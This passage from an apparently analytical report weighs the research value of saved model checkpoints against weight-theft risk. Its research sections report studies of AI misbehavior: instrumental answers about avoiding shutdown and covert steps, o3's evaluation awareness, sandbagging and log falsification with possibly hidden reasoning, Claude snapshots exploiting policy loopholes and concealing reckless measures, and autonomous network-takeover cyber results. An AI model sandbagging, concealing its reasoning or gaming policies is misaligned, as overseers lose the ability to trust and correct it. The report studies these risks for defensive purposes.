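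Repeating the stage with different data is a stronger test. Kou and colleagues took the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint from before preference tuning and reran that stage with extra examples that rewarded matching the user's dialect. Up to 20,000 extra examples had no detectable effect on dialect features outside the added examples. With 60,000, a third of the data, the model matched users more, but it also used dialect when replying to people who wrote standard English. The rerun shows that examples in this stage can change the behavior, which subtraction alone could not show.

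### A rise and fall that the final model hid

According to the instrumental convergence argument, an AI system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources, avoid being shut down and deceive people who might interfere. Reinforcement learning is a natural place to look for such behavior because it rewards a model for succeeding. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for it in 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference tuning, 13 from within reinforcement learning, and the final model.

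Every checkpoint received the same 76 tasks. In one, the model is helping to organize a climate conference and learns that influential skeptics plan to attend. It has to explain how it would respond, including any steps humans might not notice. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behavior, and answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as instrumental.

| Checkpoint | Answers judged instrumental |
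|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference tuning | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% |
| Step 175 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,050 | 18.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Later training halved the behavior between the fine-tuned model and the final one, but for much of that training the behavior was well above its starting level. Comparing only those two models would miss the increase. A developer who stopped reinforcement learning early to save money would have ended up with a worse model on this measure than the one it had before preference tuning.

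The final decline is fairly well supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on three. The paper reports a p-value of 0.015 for the drop in its abstract and 0.009 in its text, but at either value the drop would be unlikely by chance. The peak at step 200 is much less certain. One task moves the result by 1.3 percentage points, and the checkpoints on either side of the peak are 8 to 12 points lower. Alparslan and colleagues also had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same answers. The two judges agreed on 88 percent of the final model's answers but on only 55 percent at step 200, which is little better than guessing. Most of the rise had already happened by the end of preference tuning, so the evidence that early reinforcement learning added to it is weak.

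Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, which may be too short for a model that reasons at length. If the length of its reasoning changed during training, the judges may have seen different parts of the answer at different checkpoints. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score could mean the model had become less likely to express such reasoning, with no change in whatever produces it. They found a similar overall drop in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, but tested only its first and last checkpoints, so it is unknown whether the score also rose in between.

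One training run is weak evidence about training in general. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) tracks a measure of internal representations through the base training of two open models. The measure fell in OLMo 3 but rose in Apertus. This is less of a problem for a developer that only wants to know about its own model.

### Evaluation awareness in OpenAI's o3

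Frontier developers rarely publish checkpoints, so most of the evidence about their models comes from the developers themselves and from evaluators they work with. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, describes how the two organizations then looked for the point in training where this began.

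The two organizations compared early and late checkpoints from a period of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's capabilities and came before any safety training. The share of answers with such remarks rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent on alignment tests, although this part of training included no alignment tests, and stayed at zero on capability tests. On both kinds of test, the model showed more of a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it, beyond what the scenario mentions.

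Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming rose steadily in a test where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model's incentives also affected the results. In another test, the model learns that its developer won't deploy it if it scores too high, which gives it a reason to underperform deliberately, or "sandbag". Awareness of the test grew during training in this version, but not in a version where low scores blocked deployment. The model didn't become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked to, so it may have become more inclined to think about tests rather than more able to recognize them.

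Such remarks matter more because they can affect behavior. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that a model misbehaved covertly more often when Apollo and OpenAI removed this kind of reasoning from its train of thought, and less often when they inserted it.

OpenAI also compared the late checkpoint with the o3 it eventually deployed, to see what the remaining training had changed. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In the sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misbehavior from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In the log test, metagaming dropped from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehavior from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have metagamed less in the log test, or it may have learned to keep its metagaming out of its written reasoning, and the researchers can't yet tell which. A checkpoint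 from before safety training is valuable because researchers can try out methods of detecting hidden metagaming on a model that still writes it down.

The training stage that produces evaluation awareness also varies between models. Hobbhahn believes that it came mostly from alignment training in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but grew during capability training in o3. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of it. A developer that relied on another company's result could easily try to fix the wrong stage.

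### Snapshots of Claude models

A capability can also change between two checkpoints of what the public considers a single model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks. One simulation is a 32-step takeover of a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model was the first to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had succeeded in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had never completed.

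With only ten attempts, two equally good checkpoints could differ by three or more completions on the first network about a quarter of the time. The success on the second network makes a real improvement more likely. Neither network had active defenders, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-protected company. AISI also doesn't say what training separated the two checkpoints, so nobody outside Anthropic can attribute the change to a particular training stage. A safety test applies to the checkpoint that evaluators tested, so a developer that keeps training has to test again.

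Anthropic has tested several snapshots of its models before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a check for sandbagging, in a passage quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests of dangerous capabilities. They came from the final model, two partially trained snapshots, and a "helpful-only" version trained without the usual refusals. Another Claude model graded the transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, and a researcher read the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

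If the grader missed nothing, this result makes it unlikely that the true rate across the whole mixture was above about 0.3 percent. The limit for any one snapshot is looser, since each supplied only some of the transcripts. A model that sandbagged without writing about it might also have escaped notice. Anthropic's staff partly addressed this by examining cases where scores dropped sharply from earlier checkpoints to later ones. Abilities usually improve during training, so a sharp drop may mean the model is holding back. A developer needs scores from earlier checkpoints to detect such a drop.

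Other system cards mention earlier checkpoints more briefly. According to Hobbhahn, the one for Claude Opus 4.5 says that remarks about being tested became more common during training. It also describes a customer-service test in which the model found loopholes in a policy against modifications. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's statement that this behavior persisted across several checkpoints, though clearer wording of the policy removed it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that earlier versions took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seemed to conceal those measures.

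### Testing during the run and returning later

A developer that wants to know whether a dangerous ability is growing should test the model during training, when it can still pause the run or tighten security. After testing each checkpoint, the developer can delete it and keep only the scores. Some tests are too slow to run on every checkpoint. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, so ten attempts at one network can use a billion tokens. A developer might run quick tests on most checkpoints and slow tests on a few, which it would have to keep until the results came in.

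The o3 investigation started instead with a remark that people noticed in the finished model. With the early and late checkpoints, OpenAI and Apollo could go back and run tests they had designed for another purpose.

Saving a model's answers is a useful compromise. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 4 GB as text, compared with 2 TB for the weights of a trillion-parameter model, and researchers can grade them again whenever they think of a new question. Alparslan and colleagues regraded their stored answers with a second judge. Researchers could also have discovered from saved transcripts that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" in o3's reasoning gradually came to refer to whoever might be monitoring or grading the model. But saved answers can't show how the model would have responded to a new prompt. Somebody had to run each checkpoint on both versions of the sandbagging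 test to find out that test awareness depended on the incentive.

A developer also needs stored weights to repair a fault as Kou and colleagues did, by returning to the checkpoint before the fault and repeating the training stage with different data.

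## How an extra checkpoint or copy changes the risk of theft

A thief could steal any checkpoint that a developer keeps for research. The case for keeping few checkpoints rests on three premises: one poorly protected copy defeats the protection on all the others, intermediate checkpoints are worth stealing, and keeping more of them for research increases the number of copies and the number of people who can read them. Each premise is true only in some circumstances, and those circumstances usually affect the risk of theft more than the number of checkpoints does.

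### RAND's rules on copies

A thief needs only one copy, and guards at the main data center don't protect one on a forgotten research server. RAND says that heavy investment against one kind of intrusion doesn't make up for neglecting another. Its list of past breaches includes one in which attackers got into the Sands casino company's network through a poorly protected test server. RAND also cites a 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

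A security team can't restrict, monitor or delete a copy it doesn't know about. RAND advises developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of controlled and monitored systems, and calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security.

The rules depend on whom the developer wants to keep out. Security level 2 (SL2) is meant to stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no specific target. At SL2, the developer keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, encrypts them, logs every sensitive interaction, and gives access only to relevant employees, who may include a whole development team. RAND accepts that the internal network may contain several untracked copies, for example because researchers copied the weights to a separate server to use them. Every copy must meet the same rules, and the developer must either block copies that would break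 the rules or regularly search the network for such copies.

This fits poorly with the advice to centralize, which appears at the same level. A developer could follow the detailed SL2 rules without knowing how many copies it has. SL2's threat model also excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and its rules are much stricter. The developer stores weights in a few centrally managed locations, on machines that it doesn't share with less secure uses. One of these locations may hold a separate copy for research, alongside those for training and production. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy of the full weights. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

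The SL3 storage rule limits locations rather than checkpoints, so a developer could apparently keep a hundred intermediate checkpoints in its research location and still comply. The approval rule could be more burdensome, since a series like Pythia's would involve copying 154 checkpoints into that location. But RAND lets an approval cover a predetermined number of copies, so one approval at the start of training might cover the whole series.

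These rules date from 2024, and a revision that June made only minor changes. RAND's later work extends the rules. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues set out a parallel scale for protecting training methods, which they describe as building on the scale for weights rather than replacing it. Other organizations also use the 2024 scale. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) refers developers to it and recommends an established government security standard, or an equivalent, as a baseline for all "proprietary or unreleased" weights. That wording covers intermediate checkpoints as fully as finished models. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes work on a standard for the highest level, which RAND considered impossible to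 achieve in 2024. At that level, all weights outside production, presumably including research checkpoints, would be kept on a network with no outside connection.

### Independent copies and a single store

A simple model shows how much depends on where the copies are. Suppose a developer has *n* copies, and each has a chance *p* of theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least one is

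1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 20, this comes to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Now suppose that the developer instead keeps 20 different checkpoints in one store, and that a thief who breaks in gets all of them while a thief who fails gets none. The chance of a theft is still 1 percent, the same as for a store with a single checkpoint. (The 1 percent is only an illustration and not an estimate for any real company.)

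Real arrangements fall between these extremes. Copies usually share some risks, such as a flaw in software that runs on every server or an administrator who can reach them all. If a shared failure exposes every copy with probability *c*, and each copy also has a separate chance *q* of its own, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Copies also differ in how well the developer protects them. The table gives the result for several arrangements.

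| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One copy, with a 1% risk | 1% |
| 20 copies, each with an independent 1% risk | 18% |
| 20 copies, each with a 1% risk, about half of it shared | 10% |
| 19 copies with an independent 0.1% risk each, and one with a 5% risk | 6.8% |
| 20 checkpoints in one store, with a 1% risk for the whole store | 1% |

The fourth row is probably the most realistic for a developer with one careless research team. Deleting ten of the well-protected copies would reduce the developer's risk only from 6.8 to 5.9 percent, while deleting the weakly protected copy would reduce it to 1.9 percent. A security team that only counts copies could easily delete the wrong ones.

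It is reasonable to assume that copies leak independently when different organizations hold them in different buildings, with different staff and software. An outside evaluator's copy and a copy on a customer's own premises are examples. The assumption also fits accidents, such as someone leaving a storage folder open by mistake. It is poor for two backups under the same accounts, because whoever can read one can probably read the other. The second backup therefore adds little to the risk of theft, and it protects against losing the checkpoint altogether.

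Accidents affect copies more or less at random, but a deliberate attacker can look for the weakest one. If 20 copies are equally well protected, the risk may be little higher than with one, because an attacker who can't defeat the defenses once will often fail everywhere for the same reason. When protection varies, the copies together are about as safe as the least protected one. The first premise is right in this sense, but the risk comes far more from the poor protection of that copy than from the existence of the other 19.

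The single-store assumption holds only if the checkpoints stay in the store and the larger archive doesn't make a break-in more likely. If researchers download checkpoints to their own servers, the developer will soon have 20 scattered copies again, regardless of what the inventory lists. A larger archive may also attract more attackers, and it will certainly attract more researchers, whose software and accounts create openings for theft. If this raised the store's annual risk from 1 to 3 percent, the increase would be serious, but the risk would still be far below the 18 percent for scattered copies.

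RAND also calls for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker has to get through every layer protecting a copy, but needs to reach only one copy. If each layer fails independently 10 percent of the time, a copy behind two layers has a 1 percent risk of theft and a copy behind one has a 10 percent risk. A research copy that skips one of the two layers for convenience would therefore be ten times as likely to be stolen as the original.

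The chance of theft also grows the longer a checkpoint is kept. One saved for crash recovery may exist for hours, while one kept for research may exist for years. If each store holding a copy has a 1 percent chance of being breached each year, the chance of a breach over five years is about 5 percent for a single store and 63 percent for at least one of 20 independent stores. But a five-year-old checkpoint may no longer be worth stealing.

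### What a partly trained checkpoint is worth

A thief can run a stolen checkpoint as it is or train it further. Its value to the thief is therefore roughly

max(*U*(*t*), *U*(*T*) − *C*(*t*))

where *U*(*t*) is the value of using checkpoint *t* unchanged, *U*(*T*) is the value of the finished model, and *C*(*t*) is the cost of the remaining training, including the data and expertise. For a criminal group without a large cluster, *C*(*t*) is prohibitive and only the first term counts. A government with its own data centers might care more about the second.

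One measure of the first term is How2Bench, the test of everyday instructions from *How2Everything*. It has 7,000 tasks, and the score is the percentage of answers in which a judge model finds no error serious enough to defeat the task's purpose. *How2Everything* applies the test to checkpoints from several OLMo models.

| Checkpoint | OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion | OLMo 3, 32 billion |
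|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 0.09 | 1.79 | 4.13 | 6.21 |
| 40% | 7.66 | 12.53 | 17.87 | 25.53 |
| 60% | 8.39 | 15.00 | 21.96 | 26.94 |
| End of pretraining | 10.43 | 17.74 | 21.59 | 31.00 |
| After midtraining | 22.29 | 35.50 | 24.91 | 38.31 |
| After post-training | 27.36 | 40.56 | 30.23 | 43.16 |

In the smaller OLMo 2 model, the 40 percent mark is step 371,000 and the 60 percent mark is step 557,000. A thief who took this model at the end of pretraining would get a version that scores 38 percent as high as the final one. For the OLMo 3 model of the same size, the figure is 71 percent, because midtraining added only about 3 points, compared with about 12 for OLMo 2. The value of a checkpoint from before midtraining therefore depends heavily on how the developer divided training between the stages.

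The early checkpoints are nearly worthless on this measure, and even the later ones can be worse than free models. Qwen 3 8B, which anyone can download, scores 38.52 in its instruction-tuned version, more than twice the score of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. If OLMo 2 had been secret, a thief who wanted to use a model right away would have done better to download Qwen than to steal an intermediate checkpoint. An intermediate checkpoint becomes worth stealing for immediate use roughly when it outperforms the best free model.

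A checkpoint of a frontier model can be worth stealing well before training ends. The older of the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints that AISI tested was the first model to complete a simulated takeover of a company's network. It would have been valuable to a thief even though a better checkpoint was on the way.

The scores also understate a checkpoint's value to a thief who can continue the training. By token count, OLMo 3's checkpoint from the end of pretraining has already been through about 97 percent of the base model's training. Post-training adds more work, possibly a lot for a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, but the thief would still have skipped the longest stage.

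*How2Everything* shows how much a checkpoint's place in pretraining can matter to a thief who plans to train it further. The researchers took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of the smaller OLMo 3 model and gave each the same supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning that rewarded good instructions. Fine-tuning added between 3.39 and 5.36 points on How2Bench, depending on the checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.56 points to the checkpoint from 10 percent of the way through pretraining and 20.33 to the one from the end, though the two had differed by less than 6 points before any of this extra training. The late checkpoint therefore had much more potential than its initial score suggested, and a thief with the early one could not have made up the difference with the same recipe. The reward closely matched the test, so other abilities may not follow the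 same pattern.

How2Bench has other limits as a measure of what a thief would gain. The judge model agreed with the majority of human raters on 80.5 percent of the examples they checked, which is good enough to compare checkpoints but leaves room for error. The tasks cover subjects such as cooking, travel and repairs, and a model could improve at these long before or long after it became dangerous in some specialized field. To decide which checkpoints to guard most closely, a developer would have to test them for the abilities it feared.

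It could also make early checkpoints less useful to a thief by archiving them without the optimizer state. This would raise *C*(*t*) somewhat, but a capable thief could still resume training with a fresh optimizer and accept some loss of efficiency.

Checkpoints from before safety training pose a different risk, because they may have nearly all the abilities of the finished model and fewer of its refusals. Stealing one mainly saves a thief some effort, since safety training wouldn't stop someone who has the finished weights for long. Such a checkpoint may also be a worse tool, because an assistant that falsifies records is of little use even to a criminal. The o3 checkpoint from before safety training misbehaved in nearly every run of the log test.

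A helpful-only model, like the one Anthropic made of Claude Opus 4.6, is probably a more valuable target than most intermediate checkpoints because it has a finished model's abilities and will use them for anyone. There are good research reasons to make such models, but they ought to have at least as much protection as the public model. A policy that treated every research checkpoint as a lesser version of the product would protect helpful-only models too little. Giving the same protection to a checkpoint from 1 percent of the way through pretraining would be expensive and would protect very little of value.

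### What a sequence reveals about training methods

A competitor might be more interested in learning how to make a model than in using a stolen one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stolen weights, which give the thief an ability that works immediately, from a stolen training method, which can improve every model the thief builds afterward if the thief has the computing power, data and skilled staff to use it. They cite research finding that improvements in method halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who caught up on two years of such improvements would need about an eighth of the computing power for the same result.

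Even a single checkpoint reveals something about the developer's methods. RAND says a thief might be able to infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. A series of checkpoints also shows the order and timing of changes. For example, the jump in OLMo 2's How2Bench score after midtraining would be a valuable hint to a company deciding where to spend its effort. A thief might also find out roughly where training stages began and ended, and which early problems the developer later corrected.

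Checkpoint file names can reveal details of how a model was trained. The smaller OLMo 2 model has one checkpoint labeled with step 467,000 and 1,959 billion tokens, and another with step 928,646 and 3,896 billion. Dividing tokens by steps gives the average batch size up to each checkpoint. It is about 4.2 million tokens for both, which suggests that the batch size stayed constant. The Allen Institute publishes such details anyway, but a company that considered them secret would need to keep them out of its file names.

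A sequence of weights probably gives away less than this might suggest, because without the training data and its order, a thief would have the same trouble as a researcher working out what caused a change. A series of OLMo 2 checkpoints would show that midtraining helped, but not which texts the developer had chosen or how it had found them. A thief might spend a long time reconstructing a recipe that a former employee could explain quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that training methods also exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some are simple enough to pass on in a brief conversation. The experts they consulted rated several ways of obtaining such secrets through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability.

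The risk would be greater if the thief also got the data order, the training logs and the code, but these are what make a series of checkpoints most useful for research. The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people and systems hold all of it. A developer could do this by storing the checkpoints and the data separately and letting only approved experiments use both. This would be somewhat less convenient, but researchers could still rerun part of the training with altered text.

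This also qualifies the argument for a single store. Keeping 20 checkpoints in one store is much safer than scattering them across independent stores if a thief wants any one good checkpoint, but less safe if the thief wants the complete series. The chance of losing all 20 is 1 percent with a single store and practically zero with independent stores, because a thief would have to steal from all 20. For most frontier developers, losing one late checkpoint is probably the greater danger, so a single store is still the better choice. A developer worried mainly about exposing its methods might reasonably split the archive in two, with the late checkpoints behind the stronger defenses and the early ones elsewhere.

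### Whether research multiplies copies and readers

Keeping more checkpoints doesn't by itself create more copies of each one or give anyone new access. People who say it does are usually describing what happens in practice. For example, a researcher who wants to compare 30 checkpoints finds the central store slow or restrictive and copies the files to a more convenient server. A colleague then asks for access to that server. RAND evidently expects something like this, since it gives researchers' copies as its example of the untracked copies allowed at SL2.

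The number of people with read access deserves at least as much attention as the number of copies. Suppose that each reader has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a leak, through malice, carelessness or a stolen account, independently of the others. The yearly risk of a leak is about 1 percent with ten readers and about 9.5 percent with a hundred. The number of checkpoints doesn't enter this calculation, because a reader who can take one can usually take any of them. Going from ten readers to a hundred would therefore raise this risk much more than adding 19 checkpoints to the archive without adding readers.

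Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless companies drastically cut the number of people authorized to access them, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. It could leave researchers without access, because a group of 20 authorized people might consist entirely of engineers who keep the training and production systems running. RAND argues that permitted interfaces can ease this trade-off considerably, because people who use the weights through them don't need to be able to copy them.

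Research can also make theft harder to notice. At SL3, RAND calls for automated monitoring for unusual behavior, including large increases in the amount of data that moves. If researchers regularly copied all 154 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model to another server, they would move 308 TB each time, and a thief's transfer of one 2 TB checkpoint would add less than 1 percent to that. Alarms set to allow the researchers' traffic might well miss the thief's. If the experiments ran inside the store instead, and only small result files left it, a 2 TB transfer would still stand out however many checkpoints the store contained.

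## How few checkpoints research can manage with

Most studies of training have managed with far fewer checkpoints than Pythia's 154. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak, 2024) studied when models learn to repeat a list of words from earlier in a text, and used only 18 checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues used all 154 to follow individual attention heads, but skipped the search for circuits in the two largest models because it took too much computing power.

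The number of checkpoints can also vary within a study. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined how models come to represent moral content. The study used 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one every 1,000 steps. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, it used 20 checkpoints for ordinary probes and five for "fragility", a new measure of how much random noise in the activations a probe can tolerate. The first of those five was the starting weights, and the second came at step 353,000. In the smaller model, noise tolerance rose and fell within 36,000 steps, so the five checkpoints would have missed a similarly early rise and fall in the larger model.

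The number of checkpoints varies more widely in other studies. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how performance scales, has between 2 and 10 per model. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 for Pythia and 42 across the three stages of OLMo 3's base training. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) describes runs with 222 checkpoints each.

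Armeni and colleagues could choose which 18 checkpoints to use, so these counts don't show that a developer could have kept only 18. To find when an ability appeared during training, a researcher can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the ability appears once and stays, eight tests are enough to find which of 143 gaps between checkpoints contains the change. The researcher uses few checkpoints, but can't know which ones until the tests begin.

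### Where to put them

The simplest schedule is to save checkpoints at even intervals, such as every 1,000 steps. Researchers can then date late changes as precisely as early ones, but most of the checkpoints come from long periods when little happens, and the fast changes near the start may all happen within the first interval.

Logarithmic spacing puts each checkpoint at a fixed multiple of the previous step number, usually double. Saving the start, the end, and steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 131,072 covers Pythia's 143,000 steps with 20 checkpoints. A run seven times as long would need only two more. But this leaves no checkpoint between steps 65,536 and 131,072, which is almost half of Pythia's training.

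Researchers therefore often mix the two. For OLMo 3's pretraining, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses doubling steps up to 1,024,000, then gaps of about 100,000, then five checkpoints in the last 4,000 steps. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, the gap grows steadily from *s*₀ = 100 steps at the start to *s*₁ = 25,000 at the end, *t*₁ = 1,000,000. Checkpoint number *n* then falls at step

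*t*ₙ = [*s*₀*t*₁ / (*s*₁ − *s*₀)] × [exp(*n*(*s*₁ − *s*₀)/*t*₁) − 1]

The first two checkpoints after the start come at steps 101 and 205, and the last comes at step 981,536. Saving every 100 steps would have produced 10,000 checkpoints instead of 222.

With event-triggered spacing, software monitors the run and saves a checkpoint when something changes. The crash-recovery method that Sun describes does this for individual layers, saving a layer again once its accumulated change since the last save passes a threshold. For research, the most useful checkpoint is one from before the change, but the software detects a change only after it has begun. A developer could solve this by holding its recovery checkpoints for a few days and, whenever the software detects a change, keeping one from before it began.

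Alarms also miss some of the events they are meant to catch. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tests three standard alarm methods on encoders (networks that turn inputs into representations) whose quality sometimes declined during training. Even the best combinations of signal and method caught only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs (passes through the data) of their onset, and they also gave false alarms. In every case, the checkpoint with the best loss or RankMe score came from after the decline had begun. Language models may be easier to monitor, but event-triggered saves look safer as an addition to a fixed schedule than as a replacement for one.

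### How the gap limits a date

Armeni and colleagues gave models a short passage containing the same list of three nouns twice, and measured how much the error fell on the second list. In the larger models, the improvement began after about 1 billion tokens and leveled off near 4 billion, which is roughly step 480 to step 1,900 at 2,097,152 tokens per step. Their checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 were close enough together to show the improvement. With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, they would have seen only that the models could not retrieve the nouns from the first list at the start and could do so almost perfectly by the next checkpoint.

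If an ability is absent at step *a* and present at step *b*, a sudden change could have happened anywhere between them. The uncertainty in tokens is (*b* − *a*) times the number of tokens per step. The table applies this to two imaginary changes in a Pythia model, one at step 700 and one at step 100,500. Every schedule includes the starting weights and the final model.

| Schedule | Checkpoints | Range for the early change | Range for the late change |
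|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10,000 steps | 16 | 21 billion tokens | 21 billion tokens |
| Doubling steps | 20 | 1.1 billion | 137 billion |
| Every 1,000 steps | 144 | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Pythia's own | 154 | 1.0 billion | 2.1 billion |

With checkpoints saved at doubling intervals, researchers can date the early change more precisely than with 144 evenly spaced ones, but they can only place the late change within a span of nearly half the training data. Statistical methods don't date changes more finely than the checkpoint spacing allows. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses two methods of change-point detection to find when models begin to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and each date they return is that of a saved checkpoint.

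The gap also limits what researchers can say about how sudden a change was. Reblitz-Richardson found that two of four probes seemed to improve in a single jump, but rightly didn't claim a true jump. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a change that takes five steps can look the same as one that takes 900.

The spacing between checkpoints can affect which changes look important. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) breaks down the movement of a small model's weights between checkpoints into its leading directions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the directions found at 200-step spacing had an overlap of 0.850 with those found at 100-step spacing. The overlap fell to 0.743 at 500 steps and 0.527 at 1,000. A larger model trained for longer might tolerate wider gaps, but a study of how weights move needs closer checkpoints than a study of test scores.

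A sparse schedule also leaves no nearby checkpoint to use if one is defective. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's public checkpoint at step 116,000 is defective, and *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves out the results that depend on it. Without that checkpoint, one gap grows from 1,000 steps to 2,000. On the doubling schedule, losing the checkpoint at step 65,536 would leave a gap of almost 100,000 steps.

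### What a developer could keep instead of weights

Evaluation scores take up almost no space and can replace weights in some studies. Armeni and colleagues studied whether models learn to retrieve words at the same time as they improve on standard tests. They took the standard test scores from published results for 27 Pythia checkpoints, so they needed the weights only for their own retrieval test.

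A score stored from the middle of a training run can also underestimate how capable a model would be if it finished training on that much text. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken 20 billion and 40 billion tokens into a longer run with models trained on only that much text. The models that had completed their own training schedules did consistently better.

Probe results show whether a model represented particular information, but only information that somebody thought to look for. Accuracy on Reblitz-Richardson's main moral probe reached about 95 percent by step 4,000 and then stayed level, so accuracies saved after that point would have shown no further change. The average noise the probe could tolerate, a measure of fragility, fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but this drop was mostly an artifact of scale. The same amount of noise matters less in a layer with larger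 activations, and after a correction for scale the measure barely changed, from 13.8 to 15.0. Someone who had kept only the uncorrected fragility scores would have had no way to find this out.

Saved activations would have been enough for both the new measure and its correction. The probe used 480 sentences, with one averaged activation per sentence from each of 16 layers. At 2,048 numbers per activation, this comes to about 31 MB per checkpoint, or 1 percent of the weights' size. Activations are probably the best substitute for weights when researchers want to study what a model represented. Their main weakness is that they cover only the chosen inputs. Researchers also can't change one part of a saved activation and see how the rest of the model responds, which rules out most work on circuits.

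### Rerunning part of training

A developer could instead recreate missing checkpoints by rerunning part of the training, which requires an earlier checkpoint with its optimizer state, the data order, the code and every setting. If it keeps 20 evenly spaced checkpoints to restart from, rerunning the segment between one and the next repeats at most 5 percent of the run, which would cost up to $5 million for a $100 million run. At 14 bytes per weight, 20 such checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take up 280 TB, nearly as much as 154 checkpoints without optimizer state.

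A rerun doesn't normally produce exactly the same weights. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. These differences can grow. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, took checkpoints of a 77-million-parameter model, perturbed the weights very slightly, and continued training on exactly the same batches. After 1,000 steps from one checkpoint, the altered and unaltered models differed in their most likely next token 27 percent of the time. From a later checkpoint, they differed only 1 to 1.5 percent of the time. The average loss stayed nearly the same in both cases, so it would not have revealed that a rerun had diverged. Perturbing the optimizer state had about as large an effect, so weights alone are a poor starting point for a rerun.

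Rerunning a late segment of training should reproduce the original more faithfully than rerunning an early one. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny perturbations during an initial "chaotic" phase reliably send training down a different path, and that this effect fades quickly afterward. Rerunning everything from the start is the least promising option. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a 1-billion-parameter model twice with its original random seed, and the new models resembled the original only slightly more than independent runs did.

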